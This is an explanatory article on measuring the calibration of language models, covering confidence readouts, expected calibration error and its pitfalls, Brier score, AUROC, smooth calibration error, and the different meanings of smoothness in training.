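# Calibration of Language Models and the Effect of Smoothness-Promoting Training

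## What do calibration and smoothness mean for a language model?

A language model is calibrated when the confidence it attaches to its answers matches how often those answers are right. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Many language models are poorly calibrated, mostly because they are overconfident, and researchers have tried many fixes. One group of fixes promotes smoothness, on the rough idea that a model whose output changes gradually will also be less prone to extreme confidence. Whether this works is an empirical question, but a confusing one, because "smooth" has at least three meanings in this literature and "calibrated" is easy to mistake for "accurate" or "informative".

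### How a language model arrives at a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, a doctoral thesis with experiments on smoothness and calibration, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

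$$P(t_1,\dots,t_T)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The network does not produce the probabilities directly. Its last layer gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_N$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z_i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The leading option stays the same but its probability rises, so the scale of the logits can change a model's confidence without changing its answers.

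Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the responses as the reward. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use as a chatbot. All training after next-token prediction is called post-training, and it tends to damage the base model's calibration.

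Researchers can also adapt a model in an older and narrower way, by fine-tuning it for classification. They add a small output layer with one logit per label to a pretrained network and train it on labelled examples. GLUE, a standard collection of such tasks, includes one where the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative ("This movie was absolutely fantastic!" is positive) and another where it determines whether one sentence follows from another. In both tasks, the larger of the two softmax probabilities serves as the confidence. Jukić fine-tuned models on GLUE tasks, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 down to BERT, which has 110 million parameters and learned by filling in missing words rather than by predicting the next one. A two-label sentiment classifier is very different from a chatbot, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

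### Calibration is not accuracy, and it is not discrimination

The idea of calibration comes from forecasting. Events that a forecaster gives a 25% chance should happen 25% of the time. In an illustrative example on the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* page, a system is overconfident when it gives unusual warmth a 65% probability, because the warmth arrives closer to 55% of the time.

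Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, state the condition formally. Let $p(x)$ be the predicted probability for case $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it ever outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid p(x)=v\,]=v$$

For a language model, the event being predicted is that its answer is right. The confidence might be the softmax probability of the chosen answer or a number the model writes in its reply, and the two can differ. Either way, calibration is a property of a whole population of answers and cannot be checked on a single one. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated predictors can give tomorrow a 60% and a 30% chance of rain without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

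Calibration matters because it lets people act on predicted probabilities. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9. The best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu show that this rule is still the best one for somebody who has only an imperfect forecast, provided the forecast is calibrated. However, developers seldom publish calibration figures for language models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

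A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. *Forecast verification*, an online guide that meteorologists maintain, includes a made-up year with rain on 105 of 365 days. A forecaster who gave a 29% chance of rain every day that year would be calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The official forecast in the example was "rain" on 120 days, of which 82 were wet, and "no rain" on 245 days, of which 23 were wet. A second forecaster who turned those forecasts into probabilities, giving 68% on the 120 days and 9% on the 245, would also be calibrated. Someone who had to decide each day whether to hold a party outdoors, and who minded a soaked party exactly as much as one moved inside unnecessarily, would choose wrongly on 105 days using the first forecaster's probabilities and on 61 using the second's.

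The missing quality is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the colleague scores 0.82. AUROC depends only on the ranking of confidences, so raising them all by the same amount doesn't change the score.

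Conversely, a model can discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes one that outputs slightly above 0.5 for every positive case and slightly below 0.5 for every negative one, so each probability is off by about 0.5.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a third quantity. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence is calibrated, even though it is less accurate than a miscalibrated model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 99%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one is calibrated, because the calibrated one flags its errors. Strictly, flagging errors depends on discrimination, since a model with 90% accuracy that gave 90% confidence to every answer would be calibrated without flagging any errors.

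Training can improve one of these quantities without improving the other. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised the squared gap between its stated confidence and whether it was right. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly changed how often it gave each of a few common confidence values. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

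Calibration measures can favour uninformative forecasts. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who ignores all the evidence and reports the base rate does at least as well as an honest one on every previously known measure of calibration error. This strategy works less well on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, because that score reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

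### Smoothness, the Lipschitz constant and the Jacobian

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". The most useful precise version of it is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input:

$$L=\sup_{x_1\neq x_2}\frac{\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert}{\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert}$$

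If $L$ is 2, then moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by 0.2 at most, wherever one starts.

Researchers can't check every pair of inputs, so in practice they work with derivatives. A network has many inputs and many outputs, so its derivative at a point is a matrix, called the Jacobian. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. The matrix's spectral norm, its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small step in the input. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard result that, within a ball of inputs, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function equals the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian in that ball.

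With one input and one output the whole business fits on a line. Take

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(wx)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}},\qquad f'(x)=w\,f(x)\,\bigl(1-f(x)\bigr)$$

This is the softmax for two options, with $wx$ as the gap between their logits. The product $f(1-f)$ has a maximum of 1/4, at $x=0$, where $f$ is 1/2. For positive $w$ the steepest slope is therefore $w/4$, which is the Lipschitz constant. With $w=1$ the constant is 0.25, and moving $x$ from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the output from 0.38 to 0.62. With $w=8$ the constant is 2, and the same move raises the output from 0.02 to 0.98.

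The Lipschitz constant reflects only the steepest part of a function. The steep version of $f$, for example, is almost perfectly flat at $x=2$. Many papers therefore use a local Lipschitz constant, which holds near a given input. Even the worst case is hard to determine for a deep network. The constants of successive layers multiply, as Rosca and colleagues note, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024 for the whole network, but the true constant may be far lower. Yudin and colleagues prove that the final softmax has a constant of only 1/2. The usual form of self-attention, which lets each token in a language model draw on the others, has no finite constant over all inputs.

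A function whose output never changes has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Rosca and colleagues describe it as "very smooth, but not very useful". Like the constant weather forecaster, a model that gave the base rate for every input would be perfectly calibrated but useless, and it would also be perfectly smooth. Any method that flattens a model may move it towards this extreme, so a lower calibration error after smoothing means little without also checking discrimination.

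Text poses a further problem because a token is one item from a fixed list and can't be changed by a small amount, so a function of tokens has no slope. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers (768 in BERT-base). Training places the embeddings of words from similar contexts close together. The rest of the network is a function of these continuous inputs, so it has a Jacobian. Input smoothness in a language model therefore means that small changes in the embeddings cause only small changes in the model's internal representations or outputs.

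The stand-in is imperfect because most points between two embeddings correspond to no word. Closeness also reflects shared contexts rather than shared meaning, so "good" and "bad" can be close together even though swapping them reverses the sentiment of a review. A typing error that a reader barely notices may also split a word into different tokens with very different vectors. Jukić tested models both by perturbing the embeddings and by masking whole tokens.

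### Three different things called smoothness

The Lipschitz constant discussed so far measures input smoothness. To make a model smoother in this sense, researchers add a penalty on the size of the Jacobian to the training loss, or they constrain the weight matrices directly. Spectral normalisation, for example, rescales a weight matrix so that its largest singular value stays below a chosen bound.

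Label smoothing changes the training targets. Normally the target for a four-option question is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, and the loss keeps falling as the model drives the logits further apart, without limit. With label smoothing of 0.1, the target is nine parts correct label and one part uniform distribution, which gives 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the logits is about 3.6, and a wider gap increases it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists the technique among training methods that temper confidence. But label smoothing doesn't limit how steeply the output changes with the input, so a network can meet these targets exactly and still flip from 0.925 on one option to 0.925 on another between two neighbouring inputs.

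The remaining sense of smoothness concerns the weights. A flat minimum is a set of weights whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for one. At each step, it finds the nearby weights where the loss is worst, then updates the model to reduce the loss there. It does not perturb the inputs. Jukić's experiments compare SAM and the Jacobian penalties as competing methods.

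A function can be steep in its inputs and flat in its weights at the same point, as the sigmoid $f = \sigma(wx)$ shows. Its slope with respect to the input $x$ is $w f(1-f)$, and its slope with respect to the weight $w$ is $x f(1-f)$. At $x=0$ with $w=8$, the input slope is 2, its maximum for that weight, while the weight slope is zero. Label smoothing, Jacobian penalties and SAM are therefore different interventions, and a trial in which label smoothing lowered calibration error is not evidence about the other two.

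### Kinds of distribution shift

Calibration is always relative to some body of data. The 29% forecaster is calibrated for the year in the example but would not be calibrated in a desert. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or recalibrate a model and the data it processes in use, and several kinds affect language models.

The mildest shift is corrupted text, where the task and subject stay the same but the input has typing errors or missing words. Researchers can increase the severity of the corruption in steps, as standard image benchmarks do with blur and noise. The next is a new domain, as when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews is given reviews of kitchen appliances. Every input still has a correct label, but the vocabulary and the cues that indicate the label have changed.

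Questions outside the task are the hardest case, and they come in two kinds. A model trained on mathematics problems may face general reasoning questions, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Those questions have right answers, so researchers can measure calibration as usual. A sentiment classifier may instead receive a tax form. Neither "positive" nor "negative" is a right answer for a tax form, so the classifier's confidence can't be compared with its accuracy. Researchers then test only whether confidence is lower on such inputs than on familiar ones. They score this with AUROC, so the test measures discrimination rather than calibration.

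Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a model behaves when the data shifts. For example, a model that is well calibrated on held-out film reviews can still be confidently wrong about the kettle review.

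## How is a model's confidence read out and its calibration error measured?

To measure a language model's calibration, researchers need a confidence for each answer, a judgment of whether the answer is correct, and a formula for comparing the two. The confidence can come from the model's internal probabilities, from what it writes, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked again, and the same model's measured calibration can differ greatly between these methods. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the confidence of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in four ways on the same benchmark. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.066 with one method and 0.348 with another.

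### Reading confidence from the model's probabilities

The most direct readout works on multiple-choice questions. The researcher shows the model a question with options A to D, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and takes the logits of the four letters at the next position. A softmax over those four logits gives each option a probability, and the largest is the model's confidence in its answer. This ignores any probability on other tokens, such as the "Certainly" that might begin a chatbot's reply. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, stress that the model must see the options before choosing. Otherwise the probability of a right answer is split across its many wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

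A free-text answer usually has several tokens, so the researcher has to combine their probabilities. Multiplying them penalises long answers, because each further token lowers the product. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Their geometric mean, 0.71, removes the effect of length, but it isn't the probability of any particular event.

For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues introduced another readout, P(True). The model answers the question, then receives a second prompt with the question, its answer labeled as a proposed answer, and the options (A) true and (B) false. The probability it assigns to the "true" option is its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged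 one of them also helped.

All of these readouts need the model's logits or token probabilities. Anyone can get them from a model with public weights, but many commercial services return only text. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces among those that don't return token probabilities.

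### Asking the model, or asking it repeatedly

When only a model's text is available, we can read out its confidence by prompting it for an answer and a percentage confidence. This is easy, but the numbers are very coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence between 0 and 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 3 and 38 instead, Qwen3-30B gave numbers well outside that range in 21% of its replies. They suspect that the numbers partly reflect which numerals are common in the training text.

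Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same clustering in Qwen3-32B, which gave only eight different percentages on a whole dataset of film-review sentences. Their remedy is to average over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model writes "95%" but had a 30% chance of writing 8 as the first digit instead of 9. The expected value is then 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5, or 92%. The method gave at least 630 distinct values on every dataset they tried, but it requires token probabilities, which reading the written percentage alone does not.

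A model can also state its confidence in words, which researchers must then convert to numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly from 0 to 1. "Very high" therefore counts as 100%, so a model that was right on 95% of its "very high" answers would still show a gap of 0.05. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) instead asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase might convey. The ranges for English phrases were 23 percentage points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers also read the most doubtful phrases as more confident than the other speakers did. Assigning a single number to a phrase like "probably" hides this variation, and the calibration error of a model that hedges depends partly on how readers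 interpret its phrases.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of samples that agree as the confidence. This requires no access to probabilities, but the amount of computation grows with the number of samples. The confidence can also be coarse. With four samples, the most common answer can only have a share of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

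Free-text samples first need sorting by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the best-known method, semantic entropy. It puts two answers in one group if each entails the other, which a separate model judges, and adds up the probability in each group $C$. The entropy is then

$$-\sum_{C}p(C)\ln p(C)$$

Entropy is zero when all the samples mean the same thing and 0.67 when they split 60 to 40 between two meanings. It can rank answers from more to less certain, but it isn't a probability of being right. To compute an ECE, researchers can instead use the share of samples that have the most common meaning.

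### Why the readouts disagree

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several confidence readouts on Qwen3-32B, averaging over four text-classification datasets. The cost in the table is relative to predicting the label alone. Higher AUROC means better discrimination, and lower ECE means better calibration.

| Readout | Cost | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, for comparison | 1.0× | 0.482 | 0.223 |
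| Probability of the label token | 1.0× | 0.623 | 0.283 |
| Stated percentage | 1.7× | 0.661 | 0.235 |
| Stated percentage, weighted by digit probabilities | 1.7× | 0.670 | 0.234 |
| Two guesses with stated percentages | 2.3× | 0.689 | 0.202 |
| Agreement among four samples | 4.0× | 0.573 | 0.296 |
| Mean of several stated percentages | 6.8× | 0.678 | 0.238 |

Stated percentages are better calibrated than token probabilities here. Terranova and colleagues found the reverse on multiple-choice questions, where token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, confidence expressed in words, and finally stated percentages. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also reports worse calibration for stated confidence. On a hard ten-option benchmark where Gemma-3-4B was right 16% of the time, its ECE was 0.497 from token probabilities and 0.783 from stated confidence.

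Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options of each question, one of which is right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.066 with option probabilities, 0.191 with P(True), 0.316 with confidence stated in words and 0.348 with stated percentages. Part of the difference between option probabilities and stated percentages is probably due to the fact that the four option probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Their average therefore can't exceed 0.25, which is also the share of options that are right. When the model judges each option separately, the four judgements can add up to more than 1. A model that gave every option 60% would be 35 points too high on average.

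The readouts can also measure different things. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes confidence in one response from a model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the chance that a newly sampled answer is right. If 70 of 100 samples are right, the expected accuracy is 0.7. A model that was good at checking its own work would have a P(True) near 1 for each right sample and near 0 for each wrong one. Agreement among the samples could be 0.7, and both P(True) and agreement could be calibrated.

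Token-based confidence also depends on the prompt that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets, for a total of 20 settings. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability. The average token score (the geometric mean) was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because scores that had mostly been too low were now too high. But ECE changed substantially in individual settings, and in 8 of the 20 the change reversed which readout, stated or token-based, had the lower ECE.

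The token score's discrimination also improved, with its AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of the stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Most of the change came from the instruction and very little from the position of the answer. One likely reason is that a chatbot tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer improbable even when it is right. Because the results depend on the prompt, a claim that token probabilities are better or worse calibrated than stated confidence is hard to interpret unless the prompt is known.

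### A worked example: the reliability diagram and ECE

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of these (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of these (60%) are right.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. For example, a model with points at (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.75) is calibrated at 60% confidence but overconfident at 90%. A good diagram also shows how many answers each point represents, because a point far from the diagonal may represent only five.

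Real confidences rarely fall on just two values, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten bins of equal width. ECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example,

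$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.6\times|0.75-0.9|+0.4\times|0.6-0.6|=0.09$$

Because ECE uses absolute values, an ECE of 0.09 does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. The model's mean confidence (0.78) is higher than its accuracy (0.69), so it is overconfident.

Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them, then take the square root of the result. In the example, this root-mean-square error is 0.116, which is higher than the ECE because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Kadavath and colleagues consider this measure better motivated theoretically than the ECE, though less common.

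### Brier score, log loss and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins and is the average of $(c_i-z_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the confidence and $z_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the 60 answers at 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. For the 40 answers at 0.6, it is 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong. The average over all 100 answers is 0.222.

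When every answer in a group has the same confidence, the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac1N\sum_i(c_i-z_i)^2=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)}_{\text{the rest}}$$

The miscalibration part is 0.6 × 0.15², or 0.0135. The rest is (0.6 × 0.75 × 0.25) + (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.2085. This second part would be zero only if each group were entirely right or entirely wrong.

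About 94% of this model's Brier score comes from sources other than miscalibration. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 50% for every fair coin toss has a Brier score of 0.25. A training method can therefore lower the Brier score by making the model more accurate or better at separating right answers from wrong ones, without improving its calibration. The two confidence levels in the example carry very little information about which answers are right. A constant confidence of 0.69, the model's overall accuracy, would score 0.2139, only 0.0054 worse than the 0.2085 that remains after removing the miscalibration.

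Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. For a right answer, $p$ is the confidence, and for a wrong one it is 1 minus the confidence. The example's log loss is 0.662. Like the Brier score, log loss reflects more than calibration, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. One wrong answer at 100% confidence makes it infinite. When models state their confidence as a percentage, some often write 100, so researchers have to cap the confidence slightly below 1 to get a finite result.

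The example's 69 right and 31 wrong answers form 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, and 1,059 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.584, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Suppose a developer now corrects the model by replacing every 0.9 with 0.75:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.090 | 0 |
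| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.116 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.2085 |
| Log loss | 0.662 | 0.607 |
| AUROC | 0.584 | 0.584 |

Calibration is now perfect on these answers, but the model is no better at telling which of them are wrong. ECE can therefore be misleading by itself. For Qwen3-32B, random numbers used as confidence scores had an ECE of 0.223, lower than every real readout except the two-guess method, but their AUROC was 0.482, which means they separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

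### What changes ECE without changing the model

Merging bins can lower the measured ECE but never raise it, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. Suppose that 30 of the 40 answers at 0.6 had been right instead of 24. The model would be underconfident by 0.15 at 0.6 and overconfident by 0.15 at 0.9, and with a separate bin for each level its ECE would be 0.15. With two bins split at 0.5, all 100 answers fall in the upper bin. Their mean confidence is 0.78 and their accuracy is 0.75, so the ECE drops to 0.03.

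Equal-width bins also fill unevenly. A strong model rarely has low confidence in its chosen answer, so the lower bins may hold few or no answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore uses adaptive bins, which each hold the same number of answers, and sets the number of bins by a formula that gives 11 for 1,000 answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Adaptive bins suit token probabilities better than they suit stated percentages. If a model states 100% confidence for 68% of its answers, those answers fill almost seven of ten adaptive bins, and the way they are divided among those bins is arbitrary.

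In Kim and Kang's experiments, changing the ECE estimator shifted the gap between stated and token confidence by 0.005 to 0.027, far less than the 0.287 shift from changing the prompt. But an ECE difference of 0.02 between two training methods could still result from the choice of estimator.

Small samples push ECE up. Even a perfectly calibrated model won't always get exactly seven out of ten answers right at 70% confidence, and since ECE uses absolute gaps, these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. If answers from a perfectly calibrated model are spread evenly over ten bins, the measured ECE will be around 0.1 with 100 answers and around 0.01 with 10,000. More bins make this worse, because each one holds fewer answers. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias fades with more data only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.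 One proposal is to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of answers, so that it doubles when there are eight times as many answers.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the instability on real data. It reports the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on random subsets of a 771-item test, with 100 subsets at each of five sizes from 50 to 500. The ECE varied much more among the small subsets. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes estimating calibration error without bins. A classifier, trained on separate answers, predicts whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. The estimate is biased only where the classifier gets the direction wrong, and the bias is small where the model is nearly calibrated.

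ECE also depends on whether it is computed on only the model's top answer or on every option, so figures from the two conventions aren't comparable. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to one option and 0.1 to each of the other three on 100 questions, and its top answer is right on 55. Scoring only top answers gives an ECE of 0.15. Scoring every option adds 300 predictions at 0.1, of which 45, or 15%, are right. The gap for these predictions is only 0.05, which lowers the overall ECE to 0.075. With ten options and the remaining 0.3 shared equally among the other nine, the overall ECE would be 0.03. Kadavath and colleagues plot all the options in their charts but compute ECE on the top one, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score all four.

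Accuracy also affects ECE. If two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95 and are right 90% and 70% of the time, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.25. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that comparing models by ECE mostly rewards the stronger model for making fewer mistakes. In 40 pairwise comparisons, the more one model led in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67 between the two differences). When they compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of the total, the model that had looked better calibrated was often worse calibrated.

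This correction goes a bit far as a definition of calibration. By the ordinary definition, the model that is right 90% of the time at 95% confidence is the better calibrated one. Selecting questions by outcome can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, since dropping some of the wrong answers at 60% confidence leaves a group that is right more than 60% of the time. Still, the warning applies directly to experiments on training methods. If a method raises an overconfident model's accuracy by five points without changing its confidence, its ECE can fall by 0.05. That is a real improvement in calibration, but it comes entirely from the higher accuracy.

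### Smooth calibration error

A tiny change in a model's confidence can greatly change its ECE, a defect that even unlimited data wouldn't fix. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it gives all of them a confidence of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If its confidence drops to 0.499 for every wrong answer and rises to 0.501 for every right one, then none of the answers at 0.499 are right and all of those at 0.501 are. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.499 at both levels, so the ECE is now 0.499, although each confidence changed by only 0.001.

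Binning only makes the result erratic, because the ECE then depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two groups and gives an ECE of 0.499. Eleven bins put both groups in the middle bin and give an ECE of 0.

The remedy starts from another way of writing ECE. Gopalan and Hu show that it equals

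$$\mathrm{ECE}=\max_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(c)\,(z-c)\bigr]$$

where $c$ is the confidence, $z$ is 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, and the maximum is over all test functions $w$ with values between −1 and 1. The best test function is +1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, which makes every gap count as positive. In the two-point example it has to jump from −1 at 0.499 to +1 at 0.501.

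Smooth calibration error has the same formula but forbids such jumps. It allows only test functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so $w$ can't change by more than the confidence does. Between 0.499 and 0.501 it can change by 0.002 at most, and so

$$\mathrm{smCE}=\tfrac12\times0.499\times\bigl(w(0.501)-w(0.499)\bigr)=\tfrac12\times0.499\times0.002\approx0.0005$$

The tiny change in confidence now causes a tiny change in the error. Gopalan and Hu prove more generally that if a model's confidences change by some amount on average, its smooth calibration error changes by at most twice that amount.

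Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, describe a forecaster who gives a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Both forecasts are far off when judged separately, even though it rained on exactly 30% of the days overall (90 of 300). Their formula averages neighbouring forecasts, so it differs from the one above, but the two are mathematically related.

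Smooth calibration error is based on distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues define as the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the two-point example, this distance is 0.001, since moving every confidence back to 0.5 is enough. Computing it exactly requires the inputs as well as the confidences and outcomes. Smooth calibration error needs only the confidences and outcomes, and it stays within a factor of two of the smallest distance consistent with them. If bins are used, Błasiok and colleagues recommend adding the bin width to the binned ECE. The sum is never below the true distance but can be far above it. In the two-point example, it is 0.599 with ten bins and 0.09 with eleven.

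The smooth measure may not always be the right one. The model with confidences of 0.499 and 0.501 separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but someone who took those numbers at face value would miss this, and ECE reflects what they lose. Gopalan and Hu consider a person facing a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, and ask how much that person could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of learning how to reinterpret them. In the worst case, the loss is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. ECE is therefore more closely linked to decisions, while smooth error is better behaved and easier to estimate.

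ECE and the smooth error are also on different scales. In the 100-answer example, both equal 0.09. In the variant where 30 of the 40 less confident answers are right, ECE is 0.15 but the smooth error is only 0.048, because the test function can't change enough between confidences of 0.6 and 0.9 to count both errors in full.

The Lipschitz limit in smooth calibration error applies to the test function, whose input is the confidence, and not to the language model, whose input is the text. A model's confidence could jump from 0.1 to 0.9 between two neighbouring inputs and its smooth calibration error could still be zero, as long as it was right on 10% of its answers at 0.1 and 90% of those at 0.9. A model that always gave 0.9 confidence and was right 69% of the time would be perfectly smooth but have a smooth calibration error of 0.21. A low smooth calibration error is therefore not evidence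 that confidence varies smoothly with the input text, and neither are theorems that link minimising the training loss to this error.

### What a comparison has to report

Based on their results, Kim and Kang list what researchers should report when they compare stated with token confidence, and most of the list also applies to comparisons of training methods. Researchers should give the full prompt that produced the answers and the full prompt under which they read the confidence, including any chat formatting. They should also explain how they combined the probabilities of several tokens and how they decided whether an answer was right. When Kim and Kang replaced their lenient marking rule with exact matching, the ECE gap between stated and token confidence changed by 0.181 for token scores read after the bare question, but by only 0.005 for scores read after the original prompt.

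To interpret ECE, readers need to know the estimator, the number and type of bins, the number of test questions, and whether the researchers scored top answers or all options. They also need each model's accuracy to tell whether a lower ECE came from better answers or from lower confidence, and its AUROC to rule out that the training simply pushed every confidence towards the average.

Evaluations of stated confidence also need to report the share of replies that contain a usable number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* treats this share separately from calibration, and includes a prompt in its averages only if at least 80% of the replies contain such a number. If a training method makes a model skip the number on hard questions, the remaining answers may look better calibrated than the full set would.

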